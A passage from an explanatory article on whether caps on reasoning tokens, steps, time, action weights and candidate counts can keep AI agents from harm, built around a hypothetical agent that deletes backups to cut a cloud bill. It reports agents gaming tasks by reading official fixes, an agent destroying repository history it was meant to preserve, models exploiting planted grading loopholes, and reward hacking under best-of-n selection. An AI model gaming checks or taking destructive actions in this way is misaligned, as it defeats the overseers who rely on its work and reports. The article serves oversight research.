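But more effort can also do damage. The command-line task sanitize-git-repo requires the agent to preserve part of a software project's history. GLM-5.2 passed it at a lower effort setting. At maximum effort it checked its work more, but it also rewrote the history and removed a record it was supposed to keep. Of everything in these studies, this most closely resembles the deletion of the backups, because in both cases an agent that works harder at an assignment destroys something the assignment depended on. It happened in a single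 run, though, and nobody knows how often it would recur.

Much of the paper calls for the same caution, because the researchers saved money by running each agent task only once per effort level. If an agent passed a task at low effort and failed it at high effort, the difference may only be luck. The researchers checked some results on another benchmark with four runs per task. Agents still lost some tasks when effort went up, at rates comparable to chance, and costs still rose. The check did not cover how often Sol read the official repairs. The difference there, 26 tasks out of 44, is too large to plausibly be luck, but it comes from one model and one kind of loophole.

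### Less reasoning, more steps

Sun and colleagues also found that an agent can make up for missing reasoning by acting more. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning switched off and 5.4 at low effort on the tasks it solved at every setting. The runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much because the model reread a growing conversation at every call. This result also rests on one run per task.

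In Luna's runs, capping reasoning tokens shifted work into extra steps. A limit of zero would have looked effective on a dashboard that showed only reasoning tokens, even though the agent took four times as many steps. In software repair, an extra step often means running the tests again, which does no harm. On a company's cloud account, it may mean issuing another command to a live system with less thought beforehand.

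More reasoning does not reliably reduce the number of steps either. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 14.7 calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at the highest setting tested, again counting only tasks that it solved at every setting. Some intermediate amount of reasoning may minimize steps, and that amount would differ between models and tasks.

Choosing the right amount of reasoning effort in advance is difficult. Sun and colleagues asked models to choose their own effort level from a task's description, and the choices were not consistently better than random ones. A simpler policy is to start the agent at its lowest reasoning setting and rerun it at its highest only if an external check finds that it failed. For all eight models and on every benchmark, this policy solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting. Low effort can therefore be the default with little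 loss in success, provided a reliable check is available.

The policy has every fault of the proxy objective it uses as a check. For the cloud bill, the obvious check is whether the bill went down, and this would make the policy backfire. A low-effort run that deletes the backups would pass at once, while a run that only switches off idle machines might save too little, fail, and start again with more reasoning.

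### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Limiting tokens may not limit what the agent achieves. Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as it reasoned longer. In its written reasoning, it got distracted by the irrelevant numbers, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the numbers.

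In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study time when it didn't reason, but with more reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted the grades less well. A few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected the problem.

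In a second version of these experiments, the researchers didn't ask the models for longer reasoning. They sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. On the fruit questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70 percent for its shortest answers to 30 percent for its longest. But an answer may run long because the reasoning has already gone wrong, and R1 showed no such drop when the researchers controlled the budget, so the 30 percent figure is poor evidence that a cap would have helped. Gema and colleagues also designed their tasks to bring out this kind of failure. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer.

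The models also answered 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about safety. One set covers how the model feels about things like its developers unplugging it in favor of a better assistant. The share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted this fell from 60 to 47 percent as its reasoning grew longer. The share rose from 72 to 76 percent for o3 and barely changed for DeepSeek R1. Most of the other sets showed flat or noisy trends. The answers are statements about hypothetical situations, and Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its stated preference was real, so they are weak evidence of what an agent would do. They do fit the gaming experiments, in which the direction of the effect depends on the model and the question.

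### Gaming that needs little reasoning

Wang and colleagues assumed that models exploit a loophole when doing so is easier than solving the problem. A model that cheats should then have its answer earlier than a model that doesn't. Reasoning length won't show this, because a model can get the answer from a loophole and still write out a long derivation.

Their method, called TRACE, cuts a model's reasoning off at various points and makes it answer immediately. Let r(t) be the average reward for these forced answers when the model has had only the first fraction t of its reasoning. The score is the area under the curve:

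TRACE = ∫₀¹ r(t) dt.

Suppose a cheating model can give the rewarded answer after the first tenth of its reasoning, and an honest model only after the first nine tenths. If the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, the cheating model scores 0.9 and the honest model 0.1. The researchers judged whether a score was suspicious by comparing it with the same model's average score before reinforcement learning, when they assumed it was not yet cheating.

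Small Qwen2.5 models were trained on mathematics and programming problems with planted loopholes. In some of the mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In others, the grading program accepted any negative number. The models learned to use both loopholes. One model worked through a problem normally, then put a minus sign in front of its result.

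TRACE scores rose sharply once a model began to cheat and stayed flat for models trained without loopholes. Reasoning length changed in much the same way for both groups. Each model's divergence from its starting version, meaning how differently the two assign probability to the same text, did not separate the groups either. In one mathematics test, TRACE reached almost 1.0 on a scale that penalizes both missed cheats and false accusations, where 1 is perfect. A much larger language model that read the written reasoning for signs of cheating reached about 0.7. In the corresponding programming test, TRACE reached 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1.

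If a token cap had stopped every model after the first fifth of its reasoning, the cheating models would still have earned much of their reward, while the honest ones would mostly have failed. Such a cap would therefore favor cheating during training. The researchers think hacking happens when the loophole is the easier route, and a tight limit on reasoning rules out the harder one.

Some loopholes take more reasoning to use. In a further test, Wang and colleagues replaced the leaked answer with a small calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12. Models took longer to learn to exploit these hints but eventually earned almost the same reward. They tended to write the calculation down, and the large model that read their reasoning caught them more easily. Cutting reasoning short could therefore deprive an overseer of useful evidence.

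The loopholes in this study were planted and simple, and the models had learned them over many rounds of training, so they didn't have to search for them during the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, had to look through the project's history to find the official repair, and it did so far more often at high effort. A token limit is more likely to prevent shortcuts that the agent must discover during the run than those it already knows.

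### A token cap on the cloud account

The agent that cuts the cloud bill could delete the backups after one look at the invoice, using perhaps 500 tokens. Or it could first work through every routine saving, and turn to the backups only because its instructions are still to lower the bill. More reasoning could help prevent the quick deletion, since the agent might consider what the backups are for, but in the slow case more reasoning leads the agent to delete them.

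If the harmless check for idle machines takes 20,000 tokens, a cap of 5,000 would prevent the check but allow the quick deletion. Only a cap below 500 would prevent both, and an agent under that cap could do very little useful work. The problem is worse with the more capable model, which proposes the deletion more often and may also need fewer tokens to do so. A token cap does restrict how many plans an agent can draft before choosing one, but limiting the number of plans would do that more directly.

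Across the eight settings, the relation between reasoning tokens and bad behavior is weak and changes direction from one task to another. On this evidence, a company that lowered its agent's effort from high to low could expect somewhat less gaming on average, but not necessarily when the task is cutting a cloud bill. With some models, switching reasoning off altogether would make the gaming worse.

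An overseer might do better to look for runs that succeed after suspiciously little reasoning. If a run halves the bill after 500 tokens, a person should review it before it proceeds. This check would flag the quick deletion, but also harmless discoveries such as an unclaimed discount, which a person could approve in a minute. It would miss an agent that pads its reasoning, as the cheating models in the TRACE experiments did. Catching that agent would require a method like TRACE, which needs many forced answers and a way to score each one.

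## Steps, action counts and running time

Agents do damage through tool calls, so limiting how much they do seems more natural than limiting how much they think. Developers can limit an agent's steps, tool calls, running time or cost, often with one line of configuration. All four are easy to measure, though products differ in what they count toward each limit.

### What the limits count

Inspect is a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing AI models. AISI's *Setting Limits* describes six limits that a developer can put on an agent's attempt at a task.

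| Limit | What Inspect counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Steps ("turns") | Model calls that produce a reply | How many tool calls a reply contains, and calls that only summarize a long conversation |
| Messages | User messages, replies and tool results | How long each message is and what it causes |
| Clock time | Seconds since the start | How much the agent did in them |
| Working time | Clock time minus waiting | Waits for a busy model, a retry or a person's approval |
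| Tokens | All tokens the model reads and writes, or only those it writes | Work that programs do between model calls |
| Cost | Tokens multiplied by the model's price | Money the agent spends through its tools |

A $2 cost limit covers only what it costs to run the agent, so the agent could stay under it while renting a $50,000 server. If a second model approves the agent's actions, Inspect deliberately doesn't count that model's tokens against the agent's budget, so closer supervision doesn't use it up.

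None of the six limits counts tool calls, and a single step can contain many. TanStack's *maxIterations*, a function that limits an agent's steps, comes with a warning about this and advice to count tool calls in code that runs before each call.

Token limits grow stricter as a run gets longer, because the model rereads the conversation at every step. Strands Agents, another agent kit, notes that its total-token count compounds for this reason. If every step adds 500 tokens to the conversation, then over n steps the model reads

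500 · n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total, or about 10 million in a run of 200 steps. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. Inspect lets developers avoid this by counting only the tokens that the model writes, or by counting each token it reads as a tenth of a token.

### Defaults, and what happens at the limit

Anthropic's guide to its agent software kit, *How the agent loop works*, gives "No limit" as the default for both steps and spending. In the JavaScript version of OpenAI's kit, a run stops after 10 steps by default, and OpenAI's *Running agents* calls this a safety limit. The companies also count steps differently. OpenAI's *Runner* counts every model call, while Anthropic's limit does not count a final reply that calls no tool.

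Products also differ in what they do when an agent reaches a limit. Inspect ends the attempt and scores whatever the agent has produced, nearly always as a failure. Anthropic's kit returns an error, but the developer can resume the session with its full history and a higher limit. OpenAI's kit also raises an error, unless the developer has written a fallback reply, an option described in OpenAI's Python guide. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that runs stopped at the limit with some of the work apparently done but no way to retrieve the output.

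GitHub lets users cap what its Copilot agent spends in a session. According to GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026), a user who is present when the agent reaches the cap can raise it and let the agent resume, while an unattended run ends. Spending can slightly exceed the cap, as with Anthropic's spending limit. GitHub also ends a stuck session of its cloud agent after an hour if the session runs on GitHub Actions, its automation service.

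None of these responses undoes what the agent has already done, and a step limit may not stop work in progress. According to AISI's *inspect_ai.util*, Inspect checks most of its limits only at particular moments, such as after a model call. The clock limit, however, cancels running code. Under a step limit alone, a program the agent starts in its second step could run all night. AISI's example therefore combines a 15-minute limit on the whole attempt with a 3-minute limit on each command.

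### Two hundred readings and one deletion

A step has no standard size. In one step, an agent can read a file, start a program that runs for hours, or send an irreversible payment. A cap on steps can therefore restrict the wrong run, as two examples from the cloud-bill task show. In the first, the agent looks up the usage of 200 machines, one per step, and reports which are idle. In the second, it deletes the backups. The figures are again invented.

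| | Checking 200 machines | Deleting the backups |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with a tool call | 200 | 1 |
| Tokens written | 20,000 | 500 |
| Clock time | 20 minutes | 22 seconds |
| Cost of running the model | $2 | $0.01 |
| Changes to the account | None | No backups left |

The harmless run is larger by every measure a limit could use. A cap of 50 steps would end the check after a quarter of the machines but still allow the deletion. To block the deletion, the company would have to ban all tool calls, which would leave the agent able only to write about the bill.

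A step cap works better when the deletion comes late. If the agent checks all 200 machines first and deletes the backups at step 201, a limit of 200 steps prevents the deletion and still allows every check. But the company can't know in advance whether the deletion will come early or late.

The counts can also change while the work stays the same. Anthropic's kit can run several read-only tool calls at once, so an agent that asks about 20 machines per step needs only 10 steps for the whole check, though it still makes 200 tool calls. If the agent instead writes a short script that queries all 200 machines, running it takes a single call. A script that deletes 500 backups is also a single call. A tight limit on steps or calls might encourage such scripts, which leave a supervisor fewer separate calls to check.

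The effect of a step limit also depends on the agent's effort setting. Some agents take more steps when reasoning is off without doing more useful work, so the same limit would be tighter for them in that setting.

### What the clock measures

For an agent that works on one thing at a time, the running time is approximately

T = Σᵢ (nᵢ / v + dᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of tokens the model writes in step i, v is its speed in tokens per second, and dᵢ is the time the tools take. In the check of 200 machines, suppose that the model writes 100 tokens per step at 25 tokens per second and that each query takes 2 seconds. A step then takes 6 seconds and the run takes 20 minutes.

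Only v depends on the computers that run the model, but it can vary a lot. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that a fast mode for Opus 4.6 generates text 2.5 times faster than usual. With the same speed-up, each step of the check would take 3.6 seconds and the run 12 minutes. If the agent also divided the machines among ten subagents working in parallel, the check would take 72 seconds. A ten-minute limit would stop the original run halfway and the faster run after 166 machines, but it would not affect the parallel run. All three versions read the same data and leave the account unchanged.

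Companies therefore need to revise time limits whenever the hardware improves or the agent learns to delegate. A company that keeps a ten-minute limit unintentionally lets the agent do more each year.

Clock time also includes waiting. If a person takes five minutes to approve an action, the wait uses up a third of a 15-minute limit, and a hurried company may be tempted to drop the approval. Inspect's working-time limit avoids this by pausing while the agent waits for approval. But programs the agent started earlier can keep running in the background, and Inspect doesn't count that work. AISI warns that an attempt can run much longer than its working limit, and tells developers to set a clock limit as well.

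### What larger budgets buy

The harm in the cloud-bill example is easy to cause. Limits on steps and tokens should matter more when harm takes long, difficult work, such as breaking into a computer system. AISI and the security company Irregular tested how much more agents can do with larger budgets, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the results.

AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tasks on leading models released through November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. To keep such long runs going, AISI gave the agents a tool that condensed their history to fit in the model's memory, and Irregular did something similar.

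Newer models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in such tests. Older models also benefited, but less. The agents solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so anyone who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't do them.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. A cap therefore has to cut the budget sharply to lower the success rate much. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million, which is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. Halving the larger budget would lower the success rate only from 30 to about 25 percent. Lowering it to 5 percent would require cutting the budget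 by 96 percent, which would presumably reduce success on useful work of similar difficulty by as much.

Cost is unlikely to limit agents. At 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Irregular's averaged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. A company might not notice these charges, and an attacker could easily afford them.

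Irregular proposes judging a budget by its cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is too small for any attempt to finish, falls as attempts begin to succeed, and rises again when extra steps only prolong attempts that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible cap for saving money. It is a poor guide to safety, because an attempt counts as a success if it achieves the agent's objective, regardless of what else the agent does.

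The samples were large enough to show the overall effect but too small to give precise success rates. AISI and Irregular also could not fully separate the models' contribution from that of the surrounding software. All the tasks involved hacking, and AISI cites results from METR, a group that measures what AI agents can do, which suggest that the gains may not continue at high budgets for all software engineering tasks.

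The study suggests that companies setting limits should give a deployed agent no more steps or tokens than it had in its safety tests. An agent that looked harmless with 10 million tokens may not be harmless with 50 million. This limit keeps each run within the tested range, but it can't help if the tests were poor or if users keep resuming the same session.

### How long agents run unattended

Few agents in ordinary use come near these budgets. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

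The growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic concludes that ability was not the only cause, and suggests that people also came to trust the agent with more ambitious work. These lengths are much shorter than METR's time horizons, which describe how long a task would take a person. The data are several months old, and agents may well run longer now.

Even so, they show that an ordinary time limit would do little. At the January peak, a 45-minute limit would have stopped roughly one stretch in 1,000. A one-minute limit would have interrupted a large share of normal work and still left time for the 22-second deletion.

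People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. It asks for approval of each action by default, and people with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off entirely in about 20 percent of their sessions, a share that rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of stretches compared with 5 percent for new users. Many of them seem to have stopped checking actions in advance and started watching for trouble. That works well for a bad file edit, which they can reverse, but not for a deletion that finishes before anyone has read the command.

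In the same study, Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. Some human involvement appeared in 87 percent of the calls for simple tasks and 67 percent of those for complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the Claude model that classified the calls sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Involvement probably falls on complex tasks because approving hundreds of actions one by one is tedious, but this leaves the longest and hardest tasks with the least supervision.

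### The case for a crude limit

Step and time limits are still useful. They are simple, since a program can count to 50 steps without a theory of the agent's goals, and the agent can't argue its way past them. *Reasoning and execution cost optimization*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, warns that without explicit limits an agent may loop indefinitely without anyone noticing until they review the costs. AWS recommends enforcing limits outside the agent instead of relying on its self-restraint.

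Limits also bound exposure. Suppose that every action has the same small chance p of being irreversible, independently of the others. The chance of at least one irreversible action in n actions is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, a run of 200 tool calls has an 80 percent chance of including at least one irreversible call, while a run of 20 has a 15 percent chance. A shorter run is therefore safer for an agent that makes mistakes more or less at random.

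The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. A job writing to customers may consist largely of irreversible actions, while a search through usage records may contain none. Most irreversible actions are also harmless, such as Anthropic's example of an email to a customer. And ten runs of 20 calls carry as much risk as one run of 200, so a cap on calls per run limits the total risk only if there is also a limit on the number of runs.

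A limit can also give people a chance to intervene, but only if reaching it leads to a review. GitHub's prompt to raise the limit is a natural time for that review, but someone who sees the prompt five times a day will probably just approve the increase without a review.

### Weighting actions by reversibility

If the trouble is that a reading and a deletion each count as one, the obvious repair is to count them differently. A weighted budget gives each action a a weight w(a) and stops the agent before the total exceeds a limit K:

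Σ w(aᵢ) ≤ K.

For the cloud account, each read could count as 0.01 units, each reversible change as 1 and each irreversible change as 100, with a limit of 50. Checking 200 machines then uses 2 units. Switching off 30 idle machines brings the total to 32, which is within the limit. Deleting the backups would need 100, so the agent couldn't do it even as its first action.

Existing software can support this. Inspect lets developers define custom limits, and Anthropic's kit can reject a call that would exceed the budget. The kit also classifies actions roughly. It can run read-only tools at the same time, but it runs tools that change things one after another. It does this to prevent conflicts, not to limit harm, and it treats every use of the command line as a change, whether the command lists some files or erases a disk.

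Assigning the weights is much harder than adding them up. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of tool calls from 1 to 10, and it treats the ratings as useful for comparing actions, not as exact measurements. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records was among the clusters with higher average risk, at 4.4. These actions only read data, but nobody can take back a disclosure to the wrong person, so a budget that gave reading almost no weight would not account for this risk.

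Reversibility also depends on the state of the rest of the system. Deleting a live database might disrupt a company for a few hours if it has backups, but may end the business if it doesn't. Deleting the backups is partly reversible at first, since an engineer who notices in time can make new copies from the live data, though older versions are lost. A fixed list of weights could therefore rate deleting the backups as fairly mild. Its main harm is that it makes later accidents permanent, so a good system would have to raise the weight of many other actions afterwards. Weights that also accounted for the size of the loss would start to resemble impact measures, which try to limit an agent's effect on the world.

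A simpler version drops the budget for irreversible actions and has a person approve each one. If Anthropic's figure of 0.8 percent held for a given company, there would be about one request per 125 tool calls. The check of 200 machines would produce no requests. Anthropic argues against requiring approval for every action, because this adds friction without necessarily improving safety, but people may still pay attention to requests this rare. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a user asks an agent to delete a production database, a reviewer rejects the tool call, and the model receives instructions to ask for confirmation or propose something safer.

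The approval rule still relies on a classifier to recognize the dangerous call, even when the command is inside a long script. The company can make the calls that the classifier misses less harmful by changing what its tools do. If deletions took effect only after 30 days, an engineer would have a month to notice even if the agent deleted the backups in its first step.

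## The number of candidates searched

An agent can draft several plans and compare them before it acts. Strong optimization is dangerous because the agent selects heavily among drafts using a flawed score, so a cap on the number of drafts seems to limit the right thing. A program can also count the drafts before any of them reaches the cloud account.

### Best-of-n and the deletion

The simplest way to choose among drafts is best-of-n sampling. A program sends the same prompt to the model n times and collects n independent outputs. A scorer gives each output a number, and the program keeps the output with the highest one. The scorer can be a price list, a set of software tests, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict how people would rate an answer.

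In the cloud-bill case, deleting the backups saves more than any other plan, so best-of-n picks it whenever at least one draft proposes it. If each draft proposes it with probability p, all n drafts avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of choosing it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Drafts compared (n) | First model, p = 1/1,000 | More capable model, p = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 19% |
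| 16 | 1.6% | 56% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 96% |
| 256 | 23% | over 99.9% |

The first model has to compare 51 drafts before it is as dangerous as the more capable model acting on its first draft. A company that will accept a 1 percent risk can let the first model compare up to ten drafts, but the more capable model exceeds that risk even with one.

Within one column of the table, optimization achieved increases with n. If no two plans tie, each doubling of n adds about one bit (slightly less when n is small) to the average result, measured against the model's unselected plans. No other quantity that a program can count is so directly related to Yudkowsky's measure.

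### The winner's curse

An agent overrates the plans it selects even when its scoring is unbiased. Suppose 16 plans would all save the same amount, but the agent misjudges each saving by a random error with a standard deviation of $100. On average, it will overestimate the saving from the plan that looks best by about $177. With 100 plans the overestimate is about $251, and with 1,000 it is about $324. This is the winner's curse, which *Goodhart's Curse* describes in an auction.

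In this example the curse only causes disappointment, because all the plans are equally good. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies when the curse makes the chosen output worse. The paper calls the scorer's number the proxy reward and the quality people want the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when stronger selection keeps raising the proxy reward while the true reward falls. The hacking threshold is the selection strength beyond which this happens, which for best-of-n is a value of n.

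To analyse this, Khalaf and colleagues replace each score with its percentile u among the model's ordinary outputs, from 0 to 1. The highest of n random percentiles has the density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the average true reward is

f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du,

where r(u) is the true reward of an output at percentile u. In their illustration, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. Quality then peaks at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the very top. A single draft earns 0.19 on average. The best of 12 or 13 earns 0.68, the best of 80 earns 0.32, and the best of 1,000 earns 0.03.

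Their theorem says that f either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. It requires that stronger selection always shifts probability from lower scores towards higher ones, and that the proportional gain is larger the higher the score. Best-of-n meets both conditions. The true reward must also have an upper limit and never be negative. This leaves four possible shapes:

| Shape | True reward as selection gets stronger |
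|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls |
| "Reward grokking" | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout |

The paper titles this theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but steady improvement is one of the four shapes, so hacking isn't inevitable in general. The theorem is also too strong as stated. The function r(u) = 0.81u − u¹⁰ + 0.91u¹⁰⁰ meets all the conditions, but the average true reward rises from 0.32 for one draft to 0.40 for the best of 3, falls to 0.24 for the best of 30, then rises to 0.65 for the best of 1,000. The result holds when the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the score rises, which may be common. Either way, a developer who sees improvement up to n = 100 can't assume that it will continue to n = 1,000.

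Khalaf and colleagues also looked for these shapes in real scores. They took 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, and treated the larger model's scores as the true ones. Some runs showed hacking, some showed an immediate decline, and a few showed a fall followed by a late rise. Hacking was more pronounced when they had corrupted a quarter of the training labels.

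The two cloud models also differ in how the average benefit changes with the number of drafts. Suppose that ordinary plans save between $0 and $2,000, with all amounts equally likely, and that deleting the backups leaves the company $100,000 worse off. With the first model, the average benefit is about $900 for one draft, peaks at about $1,200 for three, and becomes a loss at around 19. The more capable model loses about $4,000 on average with one draft, and each further draft increases the loss. If the deletion cost $1 million, even the first model would do best with one draft. The right cap therefore depends on how much the deletion would cost the company, which the invoice does not show.

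Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the threshold needs a sample of outputs with known true rewards. That is feasible for summaries, because a better but slower judge can rate them. For the cloud account, someone would first have to recognize that deleting the backups is a disaster, and once they had, a rule against deleting them would be simpler.

### The same n with a better or worse scorer

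The scorer also strongly affects how much good or harm a given n does. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics problems, then chose among the same answers with scorers of different quality. A single answer was right 20.9 percent of the time. Choosing with a perfect scorer raised accuracy to 77.2 percent, but accuracy fell to 53.1 percent when Hou reversed a random 10 percent of the scorer's verdicts. With a scorer that checked only the answer's format, accuracy was 21.3 percent, about the same as with no selection.

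A 10 percent error rate does so much harm because wrong answers can greatly outnumber right ones. If only one of the 32 answers is right, the faulty scorer will usually approve it but will also approve about three of the 31 wrong ones, and the program can't tell which of the approved answers is right.

Better scorers help agents too. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used different models to choose from the same pool of attempts at command-line tasks. The success rate was 90.2 percent with a small model trained to spot failures and 84.3 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger general model.

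A scorer can also mark down answers it has little basis for judging. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call this pessimism. They trained a small network to predict how the reward model internally represents ordinary answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so its error serves as a warning. The adjusted score is

adjusted score = reward − λ · (prediction error)²,

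where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues tested this on answers from a model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, with up to 512 candidates per question.

| Questions | Scoring | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| | With penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| | Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
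| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| | With penalty | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| | Penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| | With penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On school mathematics, the penalty removed most of the damage from a large n. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy with the penalty rose steadily with n, though their table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. On the mixed questions, the reward model was so misleading that ignoring it and choosing the most ordinary answer worked best. A cap of n = 16 or n = 512 can therefore have very different effects depending on which row of this table describes the scorer.

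For the cloud account, a penalty on unusual plans would discourage the deletion when the model proposes it 1 time in 1,000. It would also discourage claiming the unnoticed discount just as much, if that plan is equally rare. With the more capable model, the penalty would probably protect less, because a plan that appears in 1 in 20 drafts is no longer very unusual.

Averages can also hide unsafe choices. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision the robot drew several short movements, and a simulator predicted which would make progress without breaking a safety rule. With errors added to the simulator, going from 1 candidate to 75 still raised safe completions from 43.8 to 47.0 percent on average across 60 tasks, and lowered the share of attempts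 with a violation from 10.3 to 9.1 percent. A perfect simulator would have cut that share to 4.5 percent.

But when Khattar and colleagues looked at individual decisions, they found that the robot made more unsafe choices when it had more candidates. In a test with one type of error, they let it choose only among movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. It made 95 unsafe choices when choosing from 5 candidates and 161 when choosing from 75 at the same decisions. No filter based on the simulator's predictions can catch these choices. The backups are a similar case, since a scorer based only on the invoice gives deleting them a very high score.

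### What counts as a candidate inside an agent

So far each candidate has been a complete plan, but an agent works in many steps, and the same n can apply to each step or to the whole run. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) used both as baselines, with n = 3. In one, the agent drafted three possible next actions at every step and carried out the best. In the other, it completed the task three times, and a judge picked the best result.

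An agent that chooses among three actions at each of 20 steps drafts 60 actions. If each draft had a 1 in 1,000 chance of proposing the deletion, and the scorer always favoured it, the risk would be 5.8 percent. With three complete plans and the same chance per plan, it would be 0.3 percent. Choosing among completed runs is worse on a live account, because all three runs have already happened by the time the judge compares them. Rejecting the run that deleted the backups doesn't restore them, so this method is safe only in a copy of the account.

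Much of the comparing also goes unrecorded. A reasoning model may consider 16 plans in one chain of thought and write down only the one it chooses, so the program around it records one candidate. Even where the developer makes the reasoning available, reading it wouldn't settle the count, because a model may mention a plan in half a sentence, return to it later in a different form, or combine two plans into a third. A cap on visible drafts would also encourage developers to raise the effort setting instead, which could move the search into the reasoning, where nobody counts it.

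Tree search makes the count ambiguous in another way. It builds plans piece by piece, scores the unfinished plans and drops the weak ones. Suppose a plan consists of five decisions with four options each, and the search keeps the best two partial plans after each decision. There are 1,024 possible plans. The search scores 28 partial plans and 8 complete ones, 36 in total, and returns one. Any of these numbers could be reported as n, but none fits the best-of-n formula, because dropping a partial plan removes every plan that starts with it.

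Even a method's name can be misleading. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of planning disaster-response work with 26 software tools. A configuration labelled as tree search found a correct plan on 153 of 183 tasks, against 139 for ordinary independent sampling, but it was drawing complete plans without using the earlier ones. Independent sampling with the same prompt found correct plans on 154 tasks, so the gain had come from the prompt.

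Chen and colleagues also show how much the selection rule matters. They chose plans by vote, taking the one the model produced most often. Depending on the model and method, the vote missed an available correct plan on 18 to 34 tasks. The labelled tree search reached its final accuracy after eight drafts, while the number of tasks with at least one correct plan kept rising up to 32 drafts. Voting discards rare good plans, but it would also make the deletion of the backups very unlikely, provided the model produces some ordinary plan more often. With the same 16 drafts, choosing by vote could therefore be far safer than choosing by savings.

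The best-of-n formula doesn't apply to revision, because it assumes that candidates are independent of one another. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) states this assumption explicitly in its own model of sampling with an imperfect checker. An agent that revises a draft after being told that the bill is still too high is drawing from a different distribution than before. If each such message doubled the chance of proposing the deletion, starting from 1 in 1,000, the risk over eight drafts would be 23 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for eight independent drafts.

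### Proposals already shaped by training

Before a language model starts searching, training has made some proposals likely and others almost impossible. A count of candidates leaves this out. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) used three controlled experiments to try to separate what models find during a run from what they already know from training.

In one experiment, three language models had 50 guesses to find the lowest point of an unknown function. They saw only the permitted range and the results of their earlier guesses. They were compared mainly with CMA-ES, a classical algorithm that adjusts the centre and spread of its guesses as results come in. On 100 artificial functions with many low points, the models beat CMA-ES 82 times on average. On 100 problems based on physical systems, where good solutions are isolated, they won only 40 times. Their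 guesses on the physical problems covered 22 percent of the range, compared with 71 percent for CMA-ES. The models tended to guess close to the best point so far, even when the prompt asked them to act as a more exploratory kind of optimizer, so their 50 guesses were a much narrower search than 50 independent ones would have been.

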